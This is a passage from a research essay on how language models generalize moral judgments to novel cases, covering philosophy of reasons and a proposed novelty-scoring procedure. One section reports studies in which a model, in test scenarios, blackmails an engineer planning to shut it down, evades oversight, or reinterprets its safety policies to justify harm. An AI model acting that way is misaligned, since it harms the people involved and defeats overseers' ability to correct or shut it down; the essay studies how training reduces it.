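In the earlier coordinates for "same person" and "same past", consenting for oneself is at (1, 1), consenting for a stranger is at (0, 0), and consenting for the other copy is at (0, 1). The affine hull of the two familiar points is the line where the two coordinates are equal. The point for the other copy is off that line, so judging that case is hyperpolation.

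In terms of atoms and compounds, though, this case is only a new combination, because each coordinate takes both values in the familiar cases. The two descriptions differ because considerations that always occur together look like one consideration until some case separates them. Before anyone imagined copying a mind, people had little reason to list "same person" and "same past" separately. So whether this case contains a new consideration depends on how finely people had already divided the old ones.

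The familiar cases alone don't settle the verdict on the copy. "Consent counts if it comes from the same person" and "consent counts if it comes from someone with the same past" give the same verdict in both familiar cases but different verdicts on the copy. Neither rule is simpler, so the method that worked for the ripples doesn't work here.

One further kind of example would help. Suppose "same past" means "same memories", and consider a woman who has lost all memory of her earlier life but can still reason clearly. Most people would let her decide about her own treatment, even if it undid something she had chosen before the memory loss. That puts a case at (1, 0) where consent fully counts. If the two considerations have fixed weights that add up, the score at (0, 1) is now determined:

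f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) + f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

On this reasoning, the other copy's consent is worth no more than a stranger's. This depends on the assumption that shared memories matter equally whether or not a second person is involved. Someone could reply that memories matter a great deal when one person decides for another, because they help that person know what the other would want, even if they are irrelevant when people decide for themselves.

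With the memory-loss case included, judging the copy is no longer hyperpolation, because the affine hull of the three points is the whole plane. A single example off the line is enough to change the classification, however unusual it is. A web-scale corpus contains so many odd stories that few considerations can have stayed constant throughout it, so the strict definition of hyperpolation would rarely apply to the corpus as a whole.

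The other three cases are easier to place. The Porto tram and the party on Mars have the same considerations as familiar cases, so they fall exactly on training points. Ord calls this "autopolation". In the earlier table of ways to conceive a child, the father's donation is in the affine hull of the other three rows, with weights of 1, −1 and 1. Because one weight is negative, it counts as extrapolation in Ord's sense. This order matches most people's sense of which cases are new, but, as with the other measures, much of the match comes from the analyst's decision to treat being on Mars as irrelevant.

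### New results in mathematics

Ord also suggested that generative models were bad at hyperpolation, citing the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). This remark was fair in 2024 but is now out of date.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and uses neither of the standard ones. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*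 that in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

These proofs remove Ord's evidence that models can't go beyond their training data in this way. They don't show that the models hyperpolated in the strict sense, because nobody has worked out the affine hull of earlier mathematics. A strange new code may be a new combination of familiar algebra. Ord similarly points out that someone could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the Bible doesn't contain the idea.

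The proofs are also limited evidence about moral judgment, because new ideas in mathematics can be checked. Ord describes how evolution produces forms of life unlike any before them. Mutation generates variants without foresight, and the environment eliminates those that don't work. A proof checker can likewise eliminate the failures when a model generates many strange constructions. No such checker exists for a verdict on the copied minds, so a model might generate the right consideration with no way to confirm that it is right.

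### Whether a consideration keeps its force

The calculations so far assumed that a consideration has the same weight wherever it appears. Keysers and colleagues built the same assumption into their test. Each rule that generates their questions works the same way in every context, which guarantees that the answer to a new combination follows from its parts.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy instead holds that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. This view is known as holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with a funny remark. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. An appreciative audience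 can enable the humour to count as a reason, and a gloomy mood can make it a stronger one.

The difference between a consideration being outweighed and losing its force is easier to see with numbers. Suppose people rate remarks on a scale where positive numbers mean "worth saying".

| Remark | Fixed weights | Humour loses its force | Humour makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither funny nor offensive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
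| Funny | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Offensive | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Funny and offensive | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The verdict on the funny and offensive remark is "don't say it" in all three columns, so verdicts alone can't show which column is right, but ratings can. Researchers could take the rating for both features together, subtract the rating for each one alone, and add the rating for neither. The result is 0 if the weights are fixed, and −2 and −3 in the other two columns. Comparing a model's result with people's would show whether the model treats considerations as more independent than people do.

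Fixed weights explained both changes of verdict in the broken-promise example, so it is weaker evidence for holism than it may look. A better example is a promise to do something immoral. Tsu (2012) points out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that keeping such a promise may not be right at all. It seems odd to say that the promise gave a small reason to keep it, which was outweighed.

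Holism makes new combinations much harder to learn. If 20 considerations have fixed weights, a learner has to estimate 20 numbers. If each pair can also interact, it has to estimate 190 more. If every combination can have its own verdict regardless of the rest, it has to learn 1,048,576 verdicts, and a training set covering 10,000 combinations would leave about 99% of them undetermined.

Critics of holism point out that, even if it is true, considerations could change their force in regular ways. For example, the force of humour varies under the rule "Humour counts in favour unless the remark is offensive". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can have moral knowledge only if a finite number of considerations, defeaters and enablers work in such regular ways. Other philosophers reply that McKeever and Ridge expect too much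 of moral wisdom, which may be a skill that fails in utterly novel circumstances. If they are right, there may be cases on which even the wisest people have no reliable verdict to compare with a model's.

Another way to keep the weights fixed is to use larger parts. "Funny and inoffensive, to an appreciative audience" could be a single reason that always counts in favour. But parts this large seldom recur, so more new cases contain a part the model has never seen. Redrawing the parts turns a new combination into a new consideration without making the case any easier to judge.

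Dancy, a moral particularist, goes further than the funny remark requires. *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* quotes the claim that any consideration can have "its practical polarity reversed" by its context. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, defines particularism as the view that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the truths about right and wrong. Berker also objects that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is hard to say what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of anything. An analyst who describes cases by their considerations has the same problem, because the description is useful only if considerations contribute to verdicts in some orderly way.

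### Whether any description unites the cases

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that however carefully people write down their moral views as rules, cases will turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong to them. They need not have changed their minds, because the rules never fully captured what they thought.

McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both adding 2 and whatever the pupil is doing now. No finite set of examples rules out a later divergence. We are still right to expect people to continue with 1002. McDowell thinks this is because people share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, and that no inner grasp of a rule could add to the confidence this gives us.

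The same holds for moral teaching. A child sees what to do in a few cases, hears some of the reasons, and goes on to judge new cases. McDowell finds this remarkable but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the child had to guess a universal formula from so few examples. It makes more sense to suppose that the teaching sharpens sensitivities that the child, as a human being, already shares with the teacher.

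In a later essay, McDowell adds that the things a moral term covers may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral language. Philosophers call this shapelessness. For example, hitting, laughing and staying silent can all be cruel. Someone who had only neutral descriptions of the cruel acts might find no way to group them, and so no way to tell whether a new act belonged with them.

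Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that the facts behind the claim that evaluative terms are shapeless have more general explanations, which have nothing in particular to do with evaluation. If shapelessness is common outside ethics, it can't by itself prevent a model from learning moral terms, because models are already good at using many ordinary words whose instances share no obvious feature.

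### The argument from finite learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that shapelessness would make moral language impossible to learn. Tsu sets out their argument in detail.

1. People learn a moral term from a finite number of examples.

2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases, which is what it means to understand the term.

3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common, and that learners have picked it up.

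4. So the acts that a moral term covers have a common pattern in non-moral terms, even if nobody can state it.

The pattern can be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that if some games share feature F₁, others share F₂ and the rest share F₃, then all games have the feature "F₁ or F₂ or F₃". They say that a person who can recognize new games has learned a pattern of this kind.

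They also appeal to the principle that words apply because of how things are. Someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to point to a relevant difference between them. If right acts had no non-moral features in common, we couldn't explain why we agree in calling them right.

Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies, including one from Jay Garfield. Garfield holds that a pattern has to be short and clear enough for people to learn, and that nobody has stated such a pattern even for "game". This reply is less convincing for neural networks, which routinely learn patterns that nobody can state.

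Another reply is that people learn typical examples of a category instead of a feature that all its members share. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than they did robins. A single pattern that fitted all birds equally well would not explain the delay. John Horty's work suggests something similar about rules of thumb. Knowing what a bird is includes expecting it to fly, and dropping that expectation on learning that it is a penguin. Both accounts explain how people handle new cases without assuming that all the cases share a feature.

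McDowell himself would answer that the pattern lies in people's responses. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People who know Chinese tradition see this as an act of filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not see why anyone calls them pious.

Tsu also doubts the principle about how things are. People apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Whether two things are similar enough to warrant the same word also depends on how similarity is measured, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not provide a measure. Goodman's objection to similarity applies here too.

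The argument from finite learning shows that some pattern, however messy, connects descriptions of cases to a person's verdicts, because that person's dispositions to judge have some finite basis in the brain. But the example of adding 2 shows that a finite set of examples is compatible with many patterns. The pattern a learner picks up depends on what it treats as similar, so a model can learn the same pattern as people from the examples only if it treats the same things as similar, at least where it matters.

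### What each view predicts for a trained model

The views lead to different expectations about a model that has learned from human verdicts.

| View | On a new combination | On a new consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Right, once training has shown how the weights compare | No basis for a weight |
| Dancy | Wrong where the context changes a consideration's force in a way that training never showed | Also at risk because the new consideration may change the force of old ones |
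| McDowell | Right if the model has picked up people's sense of what is similar | The same |
| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | Right, after enough varied examples | Right if the learned pattern extends to it |

Fixed weights and holism are the easiest views to tell apart. If weights are fixed, a model that judges considerations well one at a time and has learned their relative weights should also judge them well together. If Dancy is right, errors should cluster around particular pairs, such as humour with offence, and a few training examples of each such pair should correct most of the errors. If the examples corrected only the exact combinations they contained, considerations would be interacting in the irregular way that makes most new combinations unlearnable.

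McDowell's dispute with Jackson, Pettit and Smith over patterns is harder to test. If a model's verdicts on new cases matched those of careful people almost perfectly, the model would seem to be the pattern that his opponents say must exist, because it is a finite piece of mathematics that turns text into verdicts. But case descriptions often contain words such as "betrayed" or "bullied", which are already partly moral, so the pattern would not be purely non-moral. McDowell could add that the model learned its sense of which cases are alike from an enormous amount of writing by people who share a form of life. A model's failure to match people's verdicts would not settle the dispute either, because the pattern could be too complicated for that model to learn, or to learn from that amount of data.

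A more informative experiment would train an untrained network and a pretrained language model on the same few hundred judged cases, with all morally loaded words removed from the descriptions. McDowell's view implies that the untrained network would go wrong on new cases even if it fitted the examples perfectly, since nothing would lead it to extend the pattern as humans do. The pretrained model should do much better. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept that result and say that pretraining had only supplied more examples of the pattern. To answer them, an experimenter would have to remove moral judgments from the pretraining text while keeping everything else about human life, and probably no one could separate the two.

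## What tests on moral cases called novel have measured

Researchers have tested language models on moral cases that they call new, unseen or out-of-distribution. Sometimes they mean only that a dilemma was missing from one training file, and sometimes that they doubt anyone has ever written about the situation. Most of these tests do not measure how far the cases are from the training data.

### Performance and competence

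The *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues that introduced the sperm donation case explains why testers want new cases by distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. As UAB Reporter describes it, a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it.

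Good answers to moral questions don't prove that a model is morally competent. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarizes as the risk that a model imitates moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. A model that has learned the published commentary on a famous dilemma could write the same answer as a model that weighs the considerations, but it has nothing to repeat on a case without commentary. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models weren't trained on, designed so that a model that guesses the expected answer will be wrong.

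In this test, "novel" means that the training text contains neither the case nor a discussion of it. The donation may not be novel in this sense, because the fertility society's guidance covers it. A model that condemns the donation as incest has failed whether or not the case is novel, but a model that accepts it may have reasoned well or may have learned the guidance.

Haas and colleagues also recommend a check that works on familiar cases. The tester replaces details of a scenario, some morally relevant and some not, and sees which replacements change the answer. A model that is only reciting a verdict should keep reciting it after a relevant detail has changed. The tester also varies the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked to choose from a list and when asked to reply briefly in their own words. But changing a detail can turn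 a familiar case into an unfamiliar one, so each variant needs its own novelty score.

### Fifty held-out dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small model to follow a moral theory and reported that it generalized to out-of-distribution scenarios. They call a test set out-of-distribution if it shares no scenarios with the training set. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a different source, and their test and training scenarios came from the same collection.

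An and Du took the 680 ambiguous dilemmas, each with two possible actions, from MoralChoice, a public dataset from 2023. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an action in each dilemma three times: as a utilitarian, who aims to produce the most good; as a deontologist, who asks about obligations and prohibitions; and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what the act would show about the agent's character. In 171 dilemmas, the three choices were not all the same. An and Du used the first 119 of these for training and the last 50 for testing.

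An and Du then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model, for each theory. They rewarded each copy mostly for choosing the action that fit its theory, with a smaller bonus for using words associated with that theory.

| Theory | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

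The gains of 0.757 and 0.450 are not gains in accuracy. An and Du first compute a raw score s for each theory, which is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chose that theory's action. They then convert the three raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

alignment score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ exp(s_g / τ),

where the sum runs over all three theories and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between them. With τ = 0.1, for example, raw scores of 0.80, 0.38 and 0.42 would produce the reported scores of the utilitarian model, which were 0.964, 0.014 and 0.022. Raw scores of 0.62, 0.20 and 0.24 would produce exactly the same results, because only the gaps between the raw scores matter. A model could therefore score 0.964 while choosing the utilitarian action in only 62% of the dilemmas.

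An and Du also report the best score at any point in training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell, so reporting the peak probably overstates how well the model did. The utilitarian score was highest at the last step, which is better evidence that what the model learned applies to other dilemmas.

Those dilemmas may not have been new to the model. An and Du's sample prompt asks whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, a question people have debated for decades. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) chose MoralChoice because its dilemmas, unlike trolley problems, were supposed to be new and therefore hard to memorize. The wording may well have been new in 2023, but models trained since then may have seen the dataset.

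Larger collections have the same limitation. The Delphi project, an early attempt to train a model to make moral judgments, drew on Norm Bank, which *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes as a crowdsourced and compiled dataset of judgments on everyday situations. If testers hold back part of such a collection, the model has not trained on those exact situations, but the broader the collection, the more likely the training part contains something very similar to each of them.

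### Cases that do not point out what matters

Test scenarios often contain little besides the morally relevant facts. People who ask for advice mix those facts with many other details, and a useful adviser has to pick out the relevant ones. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not test the moral reasoning that real use requires.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes an alternative that scores how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the relevant features of a case, using ethicists as the standard. On ordinary vignettes, six leading models generally did better than people without training in ethics. On new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people.

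The second set of scenarios was both new and cluttered, so this reversal doesn't show that newness caused the trouble. To separate the two effects, testers would also need cluttered versions of old scenarios and uncluttered versions of new ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* adds morally irrelevant material to existing dilemmas, which covers part of that design.

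*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also compares scenarios with altered versions. It generated 1,000 vignettes by combining areas of social life with broad moral concerns, so that the test would cover more than one area of morality. In all eight models tested, the alterations significantly changed how many morally relevant features the model listed. Even so, the paper's overall assessment of the models was optimistic. Combining categories this way is a good way to get variety, but a combination that is missing from other moral tests could still be common in the training text.

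The task can affect the result as much as the cases do. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that models' results on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks did not predict how well they reasoned about morality. The benchmark grades each answer against a rubric, a list of points that people thought a good answer to that case should include, and leading models had disappointing scores. But when other researchers asked the models to write the rubrics themselves, the models' rubrics matched the human ones better than their open-ended answers had. Some of the shortfall may therefore have come from grading answers against a checklist that the models had not been asked to produce. A test on novel cases could have the same problem if it changes the task along with the cases.

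### Training on reasons and testing elsewhere

AI laboratories care about new cases because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on similar scenarios and measured how often it still chose the harmful act.

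| Extra training | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |

Nearly tripling the amount of data with reasons reduced the figure to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a different kind of text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, and they needed only one twenty-eighth as much of it. A model trained on that text also did best on a broader assessment of harmful behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of harmful choices was 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

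Kutasov and colleagues call the advice data out-of-distribution because the user has the dilemma in training, while in the test the AI has it and must also act through software tools. They did not measure how far the training data is from the test. The moral difference may be small, since both the advice conversations and the test scenarios involve reaching a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The results are therefore good evidence that ethical reasons can carry over to a different role and setting, but weaker evidence about considerations that were missing from the training data.

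The test scenarios could not have been in the pretraining text, because Anthropic published them after the models finished pretraining. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated them as the opening of a dramatic story and then behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. If so, the model had seen similar stories in pretraining, even though the cases were new to its safety training.

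Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varied the documents a model is trained on between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a love of affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of these preferences. The first copy then favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics. The cheese examples were consistent with both explanations, and the documents determined how each copy generalized from them.

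They also compared three sets of documents about the same five rules. One set stated only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one added more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in new scenarios. Explanations did more than subrules to stop a model from reinterpreting its own safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its policies in this way 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

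Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that the effect is fragile. They invented a world of trading ships in which the model chooses crews according to a charter with seven clauses. They trained the model on documents about all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Because the charter is fictional, they could be confident that its clauses were not in the pretraining text.

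| Model | Followed the two undemonstrated clauses without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents included some examples of models following the two clauses, and the gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with general descriptions. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 8,192 choices for which the charter and the pursuit of profit gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 164 of the training choices with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

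The findings from Anthropic and from Baines and colleagues can both be right. The advice data showed Claude applying reasons to a wide range of problems, while models trained on the charter documents partly had to act on rules they had only read about. Baines and colleagues also used a simpler training process than the leading companies probably do, and a fictional charter lacks the support that a real moral consideration would get from the rest of the pretraining text. Still, a consideration common in pretraining may have little influence on verdicts if no fine-tuning example applied it. Testers should also look at what changes a model's verdict, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones it acts on.

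### How materials scientists checked the label

None of these studies scored its cases for novelty and compared the scores with the errors. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) did so for models that predict the formation energy of crystals, which is the energy change when the elements combine. The correct answers in that field come from physics calculations.

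Each test removed one kind of material from the training data, such as everything that contains magnesium, and then tested the model on the removed materials. The tests removed materials by element, by row or column of the periodic table, and by type of crystal symmetry, which made more than 700 tasks across three databases. By the usual standard, all of them were out-of-distribution, since the training data contained no example of the kind being tested.

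The models did surprisingly well. The researchers took about 146,000 materials from the Materials Project database and left out one element at a time. Their best network had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the elements, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. A much simpler method based on decision trees passed 0.95 on 68%. The failures were mostly with a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

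To find out why, Li, Rubungo and colleagues looked at where the removed materials lay in representation space. They reduced the space to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training materials lay around each test material. If the density was above a fixed threshold, they counted the test material as covered by the training data.

| Left out of training | Test materials in covered regions |
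|---|---|
| Everything in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

Most materials with magnesium were not very new to the model, even though its training data contained no magnesium. Its input descriptions included properties such as an element's position in the periodic table, which placed magnesium among elements that were in the training data. Accuracy also varied with coverage within a single task. For oxygen, it was above 0.9 in the covered regions and close to 0 elsewhere.

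More training data improved predictions for materials the training set covered, but often not for the others. As the training set for the hydrogen test grew from 10,000 materials to a million, the average error rose fivefold. The model was learning more about chemistry without hydrogen, and hydrogen behaves differently.

A language model given descriptions of the crystals did worst on most of the single-element tests it was run on. Li, Rubungo and colleagues suggest that such a model treats an element's name as just another token, so the name gives no information about which familiar elements are similar. This model lacked most of the general knowledge of a large assistant, but a moral case that gives a familiar consideration an unfamiliar name could cause a similar problem.

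The researchers' density score is a very imperfect guide to error. Predictions for some materials in dense regions were still far off, and density is related to error mainly on average. Reducing a space to two dimensions can also make points outside the training data look surrounded by it, and density changes with the choice of coordinates. Ethics research can use a different score and still follow the same design, which was to treat "out-of-distribution" as a claim to test, measure coverage for each case, and check whether coverage was related to error.

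### A procedure for moral cases

Researchers could run a similar test on a language model with a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3. The numbers in this procedure are illustrative.

1. Collect 400 cases, 100 in each of four groups: well-known dilemmas, well-known dilemmas in strange settings, unusual combinations of familiar considerations, and cases that seem to involve a new consideration. Write ten versions of each case in different words. The groups correspond to "contains magnesium" in the materials study, so they are labels to be tested.

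2. Score every case on several novelty measures before asking the model for any verdicts. These could include the distance to the nearest training texts, the number of texts that present the same case, how rare its combination of considerations is, and whether its nearest precedents conflict. Calculate each score separately for the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data, and publish the scores so that nobody can adjust them later.

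3. Ask 100 people for a verdict on each case, without telling them which group it belongs to, and record how many chose each answer. Then show them the best arguments on each side and ask again. Klitzman's interviews with fertility clinicians suggest that a first reaction to a strange case can differ from a considered judgment.

4. Get the model's verdict on every version of every case, and average over the versions. This keeps the effects of wording apart from the effects of the case.

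5. Use half of the cases to fit a statistical model that predicts errors from each novelty measure, and use the other half to test its predictions. Include the length of the description and the level of human agreement as additional predictors, because either could produce errors on its own.

6. Look most closely at cases that the measures rank differently. If two measures both call a case novel, an error on it can't show which of them is better.

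About 400 cases is close to the minimum. Suppose the model errs on 10% of the least novel 100 cases and 20% of the most novel 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.05,

so a gap of 10 percentage points is only two standard errors. A smaller effect, or a comparison between two measures that both work fairly well, would take more cases.

The reason for recording human agreement is easiest to see with invented results for two measures.

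| | Errors on least novel quarter | Errors on most novel quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A, all cases | 10% | 30% |
| Measure A, only cases on which at least 90% of people agree | 8% | 9% |
| Measure B, all cases | 10% | 25% |
| Measure B, only cases on which at least 90% of people agree | 8% | 20% |

Measure B is the better measure of novelty because it still predicts errors when the answer is clear. The quarter of cases that measure A rates most novel has the most errors, but the difference almost disappears when only cases on which people agree are counted, so measure A mostly picks out controversial cases.

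Even then, novel cases might simply be harder. The materials study suggests a way to check by deliberately leaving some cases out of the training data. An experimenter could fine-tune one copy of a model on a broad set of judged cases and another copy on the same set without any cases about consent, then have both judge the same new cases about consent. Since the test cases are identical, any difference in errors comes from the training data, not from the difficulty of the cases. A good novelty measure, computed against each copy's fine-tuning set, should predict which cases the omission reduces accuracy on most.

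Leaving consent out of the fine-tuning data would test only novelty relative to fine-tuning, because the pretraining text would still discuss consent at length. Removing it from pretraining would mean filtering the corpus and training a model from scratch, which is realistic only for a small model. The filter would also have to catch discussions of permission, refusal and coercion that never use the word "consent".

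### What counts as an error when people disagree

The simplest rule is to count a verdict as an error if it differs from the majority's. This works when 95% of people agree. But if 55% call an act wrong and 45% call it permissible, the rule counts nearly half of them as mistaken. It also penalizes a model that agrees with the 45% as much as one that condemns a harmless lie.

A better standard compares the model's disagreement with people to people's disagreement with one another. Suppose a share p of people call an act wrong, and the model calls it wrong with probability q. The chance that the model disagrees with a randomly chosen person is

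q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first gives the model's excess disagreement:

(q − p)(1 − 2p).

| People who say "wrong" | Model's probability of saying "wrong" | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 50% | Any | 0 |

This standard penalizes a model heavily for contradicting a near-consensus and hardly at all for taking the less popular side of a close question. If people split evenly, no verdict counts as an error. But a model can score better by ignoring a minority view than by reflecting it. If 90% of people call an act wrong and the model always does, its excess disagreement is −0.08, compared with 0 if it matched their split. Testing whether a model reflects real uncertainty therefore also requires comparing q with p directly.

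An and Du's design avoids the problem by measuring errors against a stated theory. People who reject utilitarianism can still agree on what it recommends in a given dilemma. But the answer key should come from several people who know the theory well, rather than from one language model's interpretation, and should leave out dilemmas on which those people disagree.

People from different cultures can also disagree. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues think testing may eventually need a worldwide effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. In the procedure above, the tester could recruit separate panels in several countries and calculate p for each one. Pooling the panels could hide that the model agrees with one country's panel on every case and contradicts another's on most.

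A model's verdict may be correct even if 90% of people disagree with it, because it may rest on a consideration they missed. The tester could show people the model's reasons, without revealing where they came from, and see how many change their minds. If many do, the model's verdict should not count as a clear error, but it should not automatically count as right, because people can also be persuaded by bad arguments.

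For the most contested cases, it may be better to test how the model's verdict changes when details of the case change than to test the verdict itself. People might split evenly on whether one copied mind can consent for the other, but most would probably agree that erasing the memory is worse if the first copy has asked to keep it. Similarly, the sperm donation is harder to defend if the father has pressured his son into accepting it, while moving the clinic to another city makes no difference. A tester can give the model both versions of each case and count an error if its judgment changes in the wrong direction, stays the same when it should change, or changes when nothing relevant has changed.

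This test requires people to agree only on the direction of the change. The tester should check for that agreement in each case, because a consideration that usually makes an act worse might not do so in the unusual contexts the test is about.
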